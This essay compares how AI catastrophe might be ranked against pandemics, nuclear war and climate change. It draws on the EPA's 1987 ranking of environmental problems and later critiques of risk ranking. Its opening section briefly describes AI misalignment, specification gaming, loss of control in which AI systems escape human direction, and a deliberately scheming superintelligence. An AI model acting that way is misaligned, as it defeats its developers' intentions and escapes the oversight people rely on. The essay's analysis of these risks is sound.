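# Ranking AI catastrophe against other global risks on a common scale

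## What a common scale for risks requires

Comparative risk assessment means estimating several risks by one procedure to rank them and set priorities. The US Environmental Protection Agency ranked environmental problems this way in 1987, and others have since tried to do the same for pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). The *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, is a well-known comparison of AI with other global dangers, but it contains no estimates. Its single sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

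The Center for AI Safety's statement lists extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them. Someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times as dangerous as AI could sign it, and so could someone who thinks the reverse. The headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does compare size, putting AI risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but no figure accompanies it. The items also differ in kind, since extinction is an outcome, whereas pandemics and nuclear wars are events that may kill many people or few. Anyone ranking these risks must first decide what the items are and what counts as harm.

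### Hazards, risks and catastrophes

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Its risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A geological fault under an empty desert is a hazard that carries little risk, because nobody lives there. For this reason, PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, adds exposure, meaning the people and property in the hazard's path, and vulnerability, meaning whatever makes them easier to harm. Researchers who study global catastrophe have been slower to include these terms. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review that began from 3,437 documents, describes early work as assessing one large hazard at a time. Critics of that work want researchers to split each risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response.

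With AI, even the hazard itself is unclear. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), treats misspecified goals as a well-established hazard. These are objectives that fail to capture what the developers wanted. But the paper also raises the question of whether this holds for every system, or only for a superintelligent one that is deliberately scheming. The answer matters because many ordinary systems have badly specified goals and can do damage even if no superintelligent system exists.

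A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 added a similar definition to Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which covers domestic security, but set no numerical threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophe as a danger that affects roughly 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, and from which recovery remains possible. The first assessment under the 2022 act, which the policy scholar Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks*, cites a report with a much higher threshold for catastrophe. For the health effects of climate change, that report reserved the term for the death of 25% of the population, or 2 billion people. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people, is one of Grey and Segerie's historical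 examples of a catastrophe but would fall far short of the higher threshold.

An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. The US Congress restricted the term to extinction. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) also counts a collapse from which civilization never recovers and a dystopia in which civilization survives but is stuck in a form with little or no value. The difference matters particularly for AI, because a permanent dictatorship that ruled by means of AI would count as an existential risk under Ord's definition but not under Congress's.

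Neither definition is easy to apply. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will certainly die out eventually, so only premature extinction can count as the catastrophe. She adds that if other intelligent and sentient beings, such as AI systems, replaced humans, an impartial judge might see no catastrophe. Congress's wording makes no such exception. Under definitions based on lost value, someone who had just watched a totalitarian regime take over the world could not know whether an existential catastrophe had happened, because they could not know whether the regime would last.

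AI misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Malicious use means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to make a biological weapon. Sources draw the line between the two in different places. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities "in ways that conflict with human intentions or values". Read literally, "or values" would also cover some malicious use, such as a system obeying a murderer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which a misaligned system does things it knows its developer did not intend. It classes harm that a system causes unknowingly as a mistake. Grey and Segerie do not require the system to know. They include specification gaming, where a system follows the letter of its instructions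 but defeats their purpose.

The review's next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), groups the risks differently again, putting loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, under "malfunctions", next to ordinary unreliability. So a reader who finds "AI" on two rankings cannot assume that it means the same danger on both. In the 2023 statement, it means any route from AI to extinction, whoever or whatever is at fault.

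### The choices behind a ranking

A common scale needs a list of hazards, and even a long list can leave out what matters to a particular reader. According to the *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organizations helped revise a standard catalogue of 281 hazards. The catalogue, PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025), has entries for malware, phishing and cyberbullying, but none for AI. It also has no entry for nuclear war as such; the nearest are "International Armed Conflict" and "Nuclear Agents". Climate change appears only as separate entries, including heatwaves, sea level rise and permafrost loss. Splitting a hazard divides its harm among several entries, so someone who ranked the catalogue as it stands would probably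 place each piece of climate change well below where climate change would rank as a single item.

Broad headings have the opposite problem, which is that they overlap. Pielke reports that Congress asked for an assessment of six areas: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The pandemic heading covers outbreaks that begin with synthetic biology, and Bengio and colleagues list biological weapons among the malicious uses of AI, so a pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help belongs under both headings. AI can also overlap with nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities would encourage both sides to automate nuclear decisions and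 would feed fears of a shift in the balance of power. If that race ended in a nuclear war, an assessor could count the deaths under AI or under nuclear war, but counting them under both would inflate the total.

A common scale also requires a decision about which harms to count. Deaths are the simplest unit, but counting only deaths gives a child and a 90-year-old the same weight and leaves out everyone who survives with an injury. Health researchers therefore often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. A death at 30 counts as 50 DALYs if the person would otherwise have lived in good health to 80. Ten years with a condition that researchers weight at 0.2, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death, count as 2 DALYs. Researchers can add such figures to compare deafness, malaria and car crashes on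 one scale.

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) fail to capture some losses. A dictatorship that kept its subjects healthy would cause hardly any DALYs, and neither would the disappearance of a language or an animal species. Many people would say that freedom and years of healthy life are incommensurable, meaning that no single unit can measure both. An assessor who counts only DALYs may have good practical reasons, but in effect gives every other harm a value of zero.

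A ranking also needs two time periods. The first is the window in which the event might happen. Congress added a reporting requirement to the U.S. Code that calls for estimates of risk over the next 30 years, which excludes a danger that will begin only in 2070. The second is the period over which the consequences count. The two periods hardly differ for a flood, but extinction could happen within the 30 years and the loss would continue for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted.

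A common scale also requires deciding whose judgment to use. For frequent hazards, assessors can start from the base rate, which is how often such events have happened. No one could have recorded a base rate for human extinction, and no AI system has ever taken control of the world, so estimates of these risks depend on specialists' opinions. Congress accordingly asked for "expert estimates". But specialists disagree so much about AI that the choice of panel is very important. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 records that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. The wider field is also rather small. Jehn and colleagues found that most research on global catastrophic risk comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, and that a small subset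 of authors wrote many of the articles.

Last, the assessor has to combine likelihood with severity. The usual method is to calculate expected loss by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 10% chance of 500 deaths, for example, gives an expected loss of 50 deaths. This method lets an assessor compare what disaster specialists call extensive risk, from frequent events that each do little damage, with intensive risk, from rare and severe ones, but it also hides the difference between them. Perhaps for that reason, Congress asked for separate estimates of likelihood and consequences, which lets readers combine the two in their own way.

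How useful a ranking is depends on the kind of scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the items, like the finishing places in a race. A cardinal scale also shows how much larger one item is than another, as the runners' times do. The safety frameworks of AI companies are mostly ordinal. OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical", for example, and Bengio and colleagues observe that such frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power. "Critical" is worse than "High", but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Such an order may be enough for deciding which risks to look at first, but it doesn't help in deciding how to divide a budget between them.

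### Two invented hazards

Suppose that Hazard A kills 1 million people every year, that Hazard B has a 1% chance per century of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that the population stays constant. Over a century, A kills 100 million people, while B's expected deaths are 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million. A ranks first by expected deaths, but the order reverses under several other measures that seem just as reasonable.

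| Measure, over one century | Hazard A | Hazard B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 million | 80 million | A |
| Most likely number of deaths | 100 million | 0 | A |
| Expected DALYs, if each death costs 10 healthy years under A and 40 under B | 1 billion | 3.2 billion | B |
| Deaths in the worst case | 100 million | 8 billion | B |
| Expected lives lost, counting 8 billion future people who would never be born | 100 million | 160 million | B |

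The DALY figures depend on an assumption about age. If A is a disease that mostly kills old people, its victims lose fewer years on average than people would lose in B, which kills everyone. Measuring the hazards in DALYs instead of deaths would then change how they compare, even though the number of people each kills stays the same.

Even in the first row, a small change in B's probability would erase A's lead. The two hazards tie if B's probability is 1.25% per century, and at 2% B leads by 160 million to 100 million. Probably no one could estimate the chance of an unprecedented event finely enough to tell 1% from 2%. An ordinal list would show A above B but not how close they are.

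There are still good reasons to rank risks by expected deaths. The measure gives every death equal weight, whatever the cause, and a government that faces many small, independent hazards will save the most lives over the long run by following it. The second reason fails for extinction, because there is no long run afterwards in which losses could even out. Grey and Segerie make the related point that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards.

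Ranking risks only by their worst case is not sensible either, because it would put B first even if B's chance were one in a trillion per century and its expected deaths were far below one. Anyone who wants to rank B first for its severity therefore has to say how much extra weight a very large loss should carry, and justify that weight to people who would choose another.

Counting unborn people raises B's place without any such weight, and 8 billion is a very modest number of them. Ethicists disagree about whether to count them. As Greaves explains, premature extinction is enormously bad if the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. The implications are less clear on "person-affecting" views, which, roughly, judge an outcome by what it does to particular people. An assessor who holds such a view and ranks risks by expected deaths will keep A in first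 place.

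## The EPA's ranking of 31 environmental problems

In February 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, its first comparison of the full range of problems it dealt with. About 75 of its managers and specialists ranked 31 problems, from indoor radon to oil spills, by the risk each still posed. Many of these problems involved pollutants that chemists could measure, so they were much easier to assess than a danger that has never occurred. Even so, the staff had to rely on judgment more than they had expected.

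### Why the agency wanted a ranking

When the EPA opened in 1970, it had little need to rank environmental problems because the worst ones were obvious. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, lists soot and smoke in the air, and raw sewage and chemicals in the water. Morgenstern headed the EPA's Office of Policy Analysis and directed the 1987 study. By 1987 the agency administered nine major statutes and could not afford to meet all their goals, and Congress had given it no guidance on which to drop. Its budget debates were mostly about small increases or cuts to each program, and hardly anyone asked whether the money would do more good in a different one.

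The idea of a ranking came out of a budget problem. In 1984 Congress greatly expanded the main law on hazardous waste, and Al Alm, then the EPA's deputy administrator, had to fund the new work without underfunding older programs. "No machinery existed to make such choices," Alm recalled in *Setting Environmental Priorities*, a 1991 issue of the agency's magazine, EPA Journal. He asked the policy office to study the question, and its staff found a wide gap between the risks that programs dealt with and the resources they received. But the managers of those programs had taken no part in the study and were uneasy about its results.

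The policy office therefore brought senior managers from across the agency into a larger study, which formally began in May 1986. Lee Thomas, the EPA's administrator, wanted them to rank the problems by risk because there was no agreed way to set priorities among them. *EPA Staff Ranks Environmental Problems According to Danger* (RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, 1987) reports that when the study came out, Thomas described it as "the first few sketchy lines" of a possible future for environmental protection.

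### What the four groups did

The staff organized their list of 31 problems around the EPA's existing programs and laws because they wanted to inform decisions about those programs. They also included some problems that were mainly the responsibility of other agencies, such as dangerous consumer products, and some over which the EPA had no clear authority, such as indoor air pollution. Some categories overlapped, so chemicals that leaked from a waste site into a town's drinking water could count under hazardous waste, drinking water or both.

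Four work groups each ranked the list by a different kind of harm: cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects, which here meant losses such as damaged materials and poor visibility. All four considered only the risk that remained under existing controls. They ignored the cost of reducing a risk, whether anyone knew how to reduce it, and whether the EPA had the legal authority to try. They also left out the benefits of the activities that caused the pollution, and whether people ran the risk voluntarily. These omissions kept the project manageable. Morgenstern adds that ignoring controllability made it "less threatening to participants", because the results would not translate directly into anyone's budget.

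The cancer group did no new research. It collected the EPA's existing risk assessments, which generally combined an estimate of how strongly a substance causes cancer with an estimate of how much of it people took in. The appendix on cancer in EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) gives these figures for the eight problems that the group ranked highest:

| Rank | Problem | Estimated cancers per year | What the estimate covers |
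|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tie) | Workers' exposure to chemicals | About 250 | 4 of more than 20,000 substances |
| 1 (tie) | Indoor radon | 5,000 to 20,000 | Lung cancers from radon in homes, some of them due to radon and tobacco smoke together |
| 3 | Pesticide residues on food | About 6,000 | 7 known carcinogens, extrapolated to 200 possible ones |
| 4 (tie) | Indoor air pollution other than radon | 3,500 to 6,500 | Mostly tobacco smoke |
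| 4 (tie) | Consumers' exposure to chemicals | 100 to 135 | 4 of about 10,000 chemicals |
| 6 | Hazardous air pollutants | About 2,000 | 20 substances |
| 7 | Ozone depletion | 10,000 extra deaths per year by 2100 | A very uncertain projection |
| 8 | Inactive hazardous waste sites | Just over 1,000 | 6 chemicals at 35 sites, extrapolated to about 25,000 sites |

The group did not rank the problems by estimated cancers alone. Workers' exposure to chemicals ties with radon for first place, although its estimate is a twentieth of the lowest estimate for radon. The group ranked it that high because workers may come into contact with thousands of substances that nobody had assessed. Consumers' exposure to chemicals ranks above inactive waste sites, although it has about a tenth as many estimated cancers. By estimates alone, waste sites would have ranked above both kinds of chemical exposure but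 below radon and other indoor air pollution, whose estimates are at least three times as high as the one for waste sites.

Several members of the cancer group were uneasy about numbering the problems. They thought a numbered list would suggest more precision than the data could support, because nobody could really tell two or three neighboring problems apart. The group kept the numbers but also sorted the problems into five broad categories. It ranked the problems mainly by the expected number of cancers in the whole population, not by the danger to the people most exposed. This choice matters for waste sites, because relatively few people may live near one but some of them can face a very high risk.

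The group on health effects other than cancer had no common unit comparable to a cancer case. Its members explain in their appendix to EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) that they had to compare harms as different as discolored teeth from fluoride and death from pesticide poisoning. For each problem, they usually picked a few chemicals, scored them for severity, potency and exposure, and scaled the result up to the whole problem. They sorted the problems only into high, medium and low risk, and thought total risk differed between neighboring levels by a factor of roughly 100 or more.

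Four problems, including pesticide residues and workers' exposure to chemicals, ranked high or medium depending on how the group scaled up its estimates. The group settled on high for all four, partly because it had studied such a small share of the chemicals. But it moved radon down from high to medium, partly because its estimate of about 200 cases a year of serious genetic damage and birth defects was uncertain. Gaps in knowledge therefore raised some problems' ranks and lowered another's. The members acknowledged that other people probably could not replicate their methods.

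Morgenstern uses hazardous air pollutants to show why the staff could not avoid such judgments. The EPA had reasonably good data on about 30 of these chemicals, which together posed a moderately high health risk. Hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might also belong in this category, but the agency had little or no data on them. The 30 could have been a small part of a much larger danger, or they could have been the worst of these chemicals if the EPA had studied the most dangerous ones first. The staff could not calculate the answer, so they agreed on one through discussion.

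The ecological group cut the list to 22 by dropping five problems that did little or no ecological damage, such as indoor air pollution, and combining others. A panel convened by Cornell University's Ecosystems Research Center helped it consider 16 types of ecosystem and 26 kinds of stress, such as toxic chemicals in water. The group looked at how far the damage would spread and how long an ecosystem would take to recover. It placed 19 problems in six ranks and left three unranked because it could not place them with reasonable certainty. It worked by debate and consensus and almost never used probabilities. In its appendix to EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), the group warned that highly visible issues may "float to the top" under such a procedure, but it doubted that a more scientific analysis would have changed the main results.

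The welfare group's task was easier in one respect because it could express different kinds of losses, such as hazy views and damaged materials, in dollars.

The staff did not combine the four rankings into one list because they had no accepted way to decide, for example, how many cancers are as bad as the loss of a wetland. Morgenstern points out that the same difficulty arises even within a single ranking. Nobody at the EPA could say whether a low risk of birth defects in future generations mattered more than a higher rate of stomach illness now. A combined list could have put either global warming or indoor radon at the top, depending on how much weight the people making it gave to ecological damage relative to cancer.

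### What came out high

No problem ranked high for all four kinds of harm, and none ranked low for all four. The most consistently serious were the common air pollutants for which the EPA sets national standards, such as ozone and lead, along with depletion of the ozone layer, pesticide residues on food, and pesticides that spread through water and air. Each of these ranked high for three kinds of harm or at least medium for all four. Indoor air pollution, global warming and abandoned hazardous waste sites had very different profiles:

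| | Indoor air pollution other than radon | Global warming | Inactive hazardous waste sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Tied for 4th | No cancer risk identified | 8th |
| Other health effects | High | Unranked | Low |
| Ecological damage | Left off the list | Highest of six ranks | Fifth of six ranks |
| Welfare effects | Low | High | Medium or low |
| EPA's effort | Low | Low | High |
| Public concern | Low | Low | High |

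Morgenstern's summary rates global warming high for ecological and welfare effects but low for both kinds of health risk. According to the appendices, however, the cancer group did not regard cancer as a significant part of the problem and made no assessment, and the group on other health effects left global warming unranked. Readers of the summary could easily take "low" to mean that someone had estimated the harm and found it small.

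Drinking water ranked high for health effects other than cancer, mainly because of lead from pipes, disease-causing organisms and by-products of disinfection. Chemicals from waste dumps contributed much less.

### Public opinion and the EPA's priorities

In the finding that attracted the most attention, EPA staff concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the estimated risks. National polls showed high public concern about chemical waste disposal, water pollution, air pollution and accidents at chemical plants. Concern was medium for oil spills, pesticides, drinking water and workers' exposure to chemicals. It was low for indoor air pollution, consumer products, global warming and radiation from sources other than nuclear power.

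For waste and indoor air, the public's order was almost the reverse of the staff's. The EPA was putting great effort into hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, which the staff ranked medium or low. It was doing little about indoor air pollution, radon, global warming or the ozone layer, which the staff ranked high for at least one kind of harm. Leslie Roberts wrote in *Science* in 1990 that the agency was spending several billion dollars on cleaning up waste in 1987, compared with several million on indoor air pollution and climate change.

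The public and the staff agreed on some problems, such as air pollution, which both ranked high. Morgenstern sets the two rankings side by side but does not calculate how closely they agree, which would be difficult because the polls used broader categories than the EPA. Some of the gap may have arisen because people who answered a poll could consider whether a risk was voluntary or fair, which the staff had deliberately left out.

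A mismatch between risk and effort also doesn't prove that the EPA was wasting money. The staff measured only the risk that remained, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already controlling it. Morgenstern thinks this happened with water pollution from factories and cities, where cutting the program might have let the harm return. The explanation fits hazardous waste less well, because those risks appeared low even though the EPA had not spent much on them in earlier years.

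The staff's method could therefore suggest where extra effort might be useful, but not where the EPA could safely do less. Even the case for extra effort was incomplete without cost estimates, because money may do more good when spent on a moderate risk with a cheap remedy than on a large risk that nobody can reduce. Morgenstern still favored moving resources toward neglected high-risk problems. He argued that the first steps in any program, such as research and public education, probably achieve the most per dollar, and that the EPA had hardly taken them for indoor air pollution. This is plausible, but he acknowledged that the staff had not done the analysis to support it.

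### The Science Advisory Board's review

According to Alm, *Unfinished Business* won praise from senior EPA staff but had little effect on the agency's priorities. Roberts reported that many people at the agency thought it too unscientific to justify changing policy. William Reilly, then president of the World Wildlife Fund and the Conservation Foundation, admired the study. He became the EPA's administrator in 1989 and soon asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review it. The board is a panel of outside scientists and engineers that Congress established in 1978. The board formed a committee of 39 people, mostly from universities, state governments, industry and public interest groups. The review was not entirely independent, since Alm, who had ordered the EPA's first study of the subject, chaired one of the three subcommittees.

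The committee praised the 1987 study for comparing risks across programs but objected to its list of problems. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990) criticizes the list for mixing pollutants, such as those in drinking water, with sources of pollution, such as mining waste, and with the people exposed, such as workers. William Cooper, the ecologist who chaired the subcommittee on ecology and welfare, told Science that dividing up problems to match the EPA's programs "makes no damn scientific sense". The list also left out habitat destruction and species loss, both of which the committee considered very serious.

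Reilly's request included a single ranking for all health risks and another for ecological and welfare risks together, as far as possible. Neither subcommittee produced a full numbered list. Cooper's sorted ecological and welfare problems into high, medium and low. The health subcommittee questioned whether anyone could rank health risks accurately with the available data, and only named four problems for which the evidence of high risk was strongest:

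| | Relatively high risk | Relatively low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology and welfare | Habitat destruction, species loss, ozone depletion, climate change | Oil spills, groundwater pollution, radioactive substances, acid runoff, thermal pollution |
| Human health | Outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution, contaminated drinking water | No list |

Several of the main results of 1987 did not change. Climate change, ozone depletion and indoor pollution were still considered high risks, and hazardous waste sites were not on either list of high risks. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the committee relied on much of the same incomplete data. The health subcommittee left pesticide residues on food and chemicals in consumer products off its list, although both health groups had ranked them high in 1987. Its members thought these problems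 might also be serious but the data were less robust. In 1987, by contrast, the group on other health effects had treated a lack of data on the same two problems as a reason to rank them higher.

For ecological risks, the committee gave more weight to the size and duration of the harm than to the quality of the data. Oil spills alarm the public, but they ranked low because ecosystems usually recover from them. Climate change ranked high because it could affect the whole planet and some of its effects might be irreversible. The committee argued that some dangers are so serious, and recovery from them so slow, that society should pay to reduce them before the evidence is complete, much as people pay an insurance premium. It did not say how large a premium would be reasonable, or how unlikely a disaster would have to be before the argument stopped applying.

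The committee also doubted that better data could ever settle a ranking. Somebody would still have to decide whether a risk to old people is as serious as the same risk to infants, or whether cancer is worse than harm to reproduction. The committee thought that subjective values would always influence such rankings, and should. Critics later attacked both the EPA's values and its reliance on experts. The committee itself objected to the economists' use of willingness to pay, which is the most that people would give up to remove or reduce a risk. It pointed out that few people would pay to protect plankton and fungi, although valuable ecosystems depend on them.

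The most important of the committee's ten recommendations was that the EPA should direct its efforts to wherever it could reduce risk the most. This goes further than ranking problems by size, because it requires estimating what each possible action would achieve and cost. The committee also wanted the EPA to treat ecological risks as seriously as risks to human health, and to routinely consider risk in its planning and budgeting. It recommended better data and more use of market incentives and pollution prevention.

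The committee thought that the public needed to understand the science better and that scientists needed to understand why the public was worried. People's fears often reflected concerns about justice and equity, which the committee considered a proper matter for government. It therefore advised the EPA to involve the public in future rankings and to help states make their own comparisons.

### What the EPA did with the advice

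Reilly welcomed the report and began using its ideas before it was finished. In late 1989 he and the deputy administrator, Henry Habicht, asked the heads of the EPA's programs for four-year plans based on reducing risk. The program heads were to use *Unfinished Business* as their guide to the largest risks until the board's report was ready. Many staff suspected that the real purpose was to take money from their programs.

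The EPA could shift little of its budget between problems. Dan Beardsley, an official in the agency's policy office, told Science that about 80% went to carrying out existing laws and fixed costs such as salaries and rent. The administrator could in theory redirect another 15%, but Congress had made its wishes for that money so clear that redirecting it would have been politically reckless. That left about 5%, or some $300 million of a $6 billion budget. Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), also blamed the laws for much of the mismatch between risks and priorities. The EPA worked under about a dozen environmental statutes with different philosophies and standards, which gave it little flexibility to set priorities across them.

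By 1990 budgets for climate change and radon were rising while spending on hazardous waste stayed fairly steady, though Roberts gives no evidence that the rankings caused this. Reilly wrote in EPA Journal that the strengthened Clean Air Act of 1990 reflected the board's priorities for human health. Senator Joseph Lieberman supported the board's approach but complained that the EPA's proposed budget for 1992 included only $4 million for its strategy to reduce children's exposure to lead, which he called the most significant environmental risk to American children.

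## The dispute over value judgments, unlike harms and expert bias

A few months after the Science Advisory Board published its report, President George H. W. Bush committed his administration to "risk management budgeting" for health and safety. Members of Congress drafted bills that would have set priorities for environmental research in the same way. Shifrin explained in *Not by Risk Alone* (1992) that the idea was to deal with the "worst first". Comparative risk assessment might now influence budgets across the government, and critics began to examine it much more closely. Some of their objections apply only to careless rankings, but others apply to any ranking of unlike dangers.

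### Value judgments inside the estimates

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive danger, denied that there is any objective risk for a ranking to measure. His 1999 paper, *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, contains the best-known version of this view: "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". *Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) explains that people invented the concept of risk to cope with danger and uncertainty. Even a nuclear engineer's estimate of the chance of an accident depends on somebody's choices about what to include in a model.

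Whether coal mining in the United States became safer between 1950 and 1970 depends on the measure. Accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, but deaths per employee rose slightly, because each miner was producing more coal. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may care more about deaths per ton, and a union leader about deaths per worker. More data about the mines would not show which of them is right.

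Discounting, which means giving harms less weight the later they occur, can also reverse a ranking. If one hazard will kill 100 people this year and another will kill 1,000 a century from now, the second is ten times as bad without discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, its 1,000 deaths count as only about 52, so it ranks below the first. The two tie at roughly 2.3%. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, points out that analysts who believe future generations have the same rights as the living can set the rate at zero. That ethical belief would decide the ranking here before anyone had collected data.

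Assessors make less visible choices when they fill gaps in the evidence. In *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment*, Belzer describes how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used five models to estimate the cancer risk from cadmium, a toxic metal. At moderate doses, the estimates differed by a factor of 100. Near OSHA's proposed exposure limit, two models gave a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,000, and two others gave practically no risk. There was no biological reason to prefer any of the five, so choosing between them was a policy decision. OSHA relied on a type of model that tends to produce high estimates.

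Belzer, an economist at the White House budget office, wanted less regulation of small risks, so he differed politically from most critics of risk assessment. But he agreed with them that agencies were presenting policy choices as science. His complaint is particularly serious for rankings. If assessors overestimated every risk by the same factor, the order would not change. But they can count deaths from car crashes directly, while for a little-known chemical they may have to make one cautious assumption after another. The chemical could then rank above a greater danger just because it is less well understood.

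Shrader-Frechette (1995), by contrast, argues on ethical grounds in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts* that assessors should worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm, especially where the possible harm is catastrophic. This rule is reasonable for deciding whether to permit one chemical, but it works less well in a ranking, because money spent on an overestimated risk is no longer available for a worse one. Assessors who report the full range of estimates, along with a best guess, let readers decide how cautious to be.

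*Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, MacGillivray's later defense of value-neutral risk assessment, recommends much the same division of labor. Scientists should try several models, show how far the results depend on uncertain figures, and leave value judgments to an explicit analysis of the decision. This is a good answer to the problem with cadmium, but it doesn't settle whether to count deaths per ton or per worker, and MacGillivray doesn't claim that it does. He accepts that people cannot decide which risks deserve priority, or how bad the consequences are, without drawing on their values.

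The objection therefore shows that no ranking can be purely scientific, but not that every ranking is arbitrary. *Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette, 1991) rejects both the "naive positivists", who think experts can estimate risks without any value judgments, and the "cultural relativists", who think no judgment about risk is better than another. For example, an estimate that contradicts the observed frequency of accidents is bad whatever the assessor's values. Assessors can also test a ranking by changing the doubtful assumptions one at a time. If a problem stays near the top under most reasonable choices, its position is fairly secure.

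### Whales and grandmothers

People who agree on all the facts may still not know how to compare a poisoned trout stream with a case of cancer. J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official, told a congressional committee that his colleagues at the agency called this the "how many whales is your grandmother worth" problem. Davies thought people could answer such questions, but he and the Science Advisory Board both expected the answers to depend on people's values, however good the data were.

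Risks can be ranked even without a common unit. Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, imagines a panel that considers the loss of 100 million acres of wetland worse than the extinction of one species of songbird, and the extinction worse than the loss of 1 million acres. The panel has ranked all three without putting a price on any of them, but its ranking implies that one songbird species is worth somewhere between 1 million and 100 million acres of wetland. Anyone who agrees to such a ranking has accepted a rough exchange rate between birds and wetlands, even if they say they could never trade one for the other.

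A harder case is when someone cannot rank two harms but does not consider them equally bad either. Suppose a panel member cannot say whether losing a particular wetland is worse than 10 cases of cancer. If the two were equally bad, 11 cases would be worse than losing the wetland. But the panel member may be just as unable to choose between the wetland and 11 cases, while being quite sure that 11 cases are worse than 10. No complete list can represent these judgments, because the wetland would have to share a place with both 10 cases and 11 cases, which cannot share a place with each other. In Hammitt's terms, the judgments violate "negative transitivity", which requires of any ranking that if A does not rank above B, and B does not rank above C, then A does not rank above C.

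For people who judge harms in this way, the objection rules out a complete ranking but still allows a partial one. An assessor can rank one hazard above another if the first is worse in every respect, and leave the other pairs undecided. The EPA staff's four separate lists from 1987 similarly left such pairs undecided.

Some philosophers object to trading harms against benefits at all. Alan Gewirth, for example, holds that people have a right not to be given cancer, and that no benefit to others can outweigh it. Shrader-Frechette, defending risk-cost-benefit analysis, replies that analysts can accommodate such a right by assigning any violation of it a value of negative infinity. This would rule out an action such as coating vegetables with a preservative that causes cancer. But it doesn't help rank hazards that already exist, because a hazard that causes one case and a hazard that causes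 10,000 would both be infinitely bad. Ranking the second hazard higher would require counting the cases.

Groups face a further difficulty even if each member has a complete and consistent order. Suppose that three panel members rank radon, pesticides and wetland loss as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Radon | Pesticides | Wetland loss |
| Member 2 | Pesticides | Wetland loss | Radon |
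| Member 3 | Wetland loss | Radon | Pesticides |

Two of the three people consider radon worse than pesticides, two consider pesticides worse than wetland loss, and two consider wetland loss worse than radon, so majority voting produces no overall winner. As Hammitt explains, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking can satisfy a short list of conditions that all seem reasonable. These include that no single person may dictate the result and that removing one item should not change the order of the others.

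Arrow's theorem applies to any panel that ranks three or more items using only its members' individual rankings. It doesn't apply if members instead score each harm from 0 to 10 and the panel averages the scores, but the panel must then assume that one member's 8 means the same as another's. Either kind of rule can produce a useful ranking, but the choice of rule may affect the order, so panels should publish the rule with the result.

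### Expected deaths and public concerns

Most of the controversy in the 1990s was about whose values should count. According to Kunreuther and Slovic, experts tend to equate risk with expected annual deaths. Other people also consider whether a danger is dreaded, whether they can control it, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether those who bear the risk also get the benefits. This may explain why citing death statistics so often fails to change anyone's mind. Listeners may accept the figures and still think a risk to a child is worse than one an adult has chosen to run.

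Baram's *Use of Comparative Risk Methods in Regulatory and Common Law* quotes at length a 1986 speech to risk analysts in which Harry Otway called research on "acceptable risk" "a numbers game". Otway said that experts had begun this research because their calculations did not reassure the public, and that they often ridiculed people's fears as irrational. Later research showed that people were responding to real features of risks, such as whether they had a choice about taking them.

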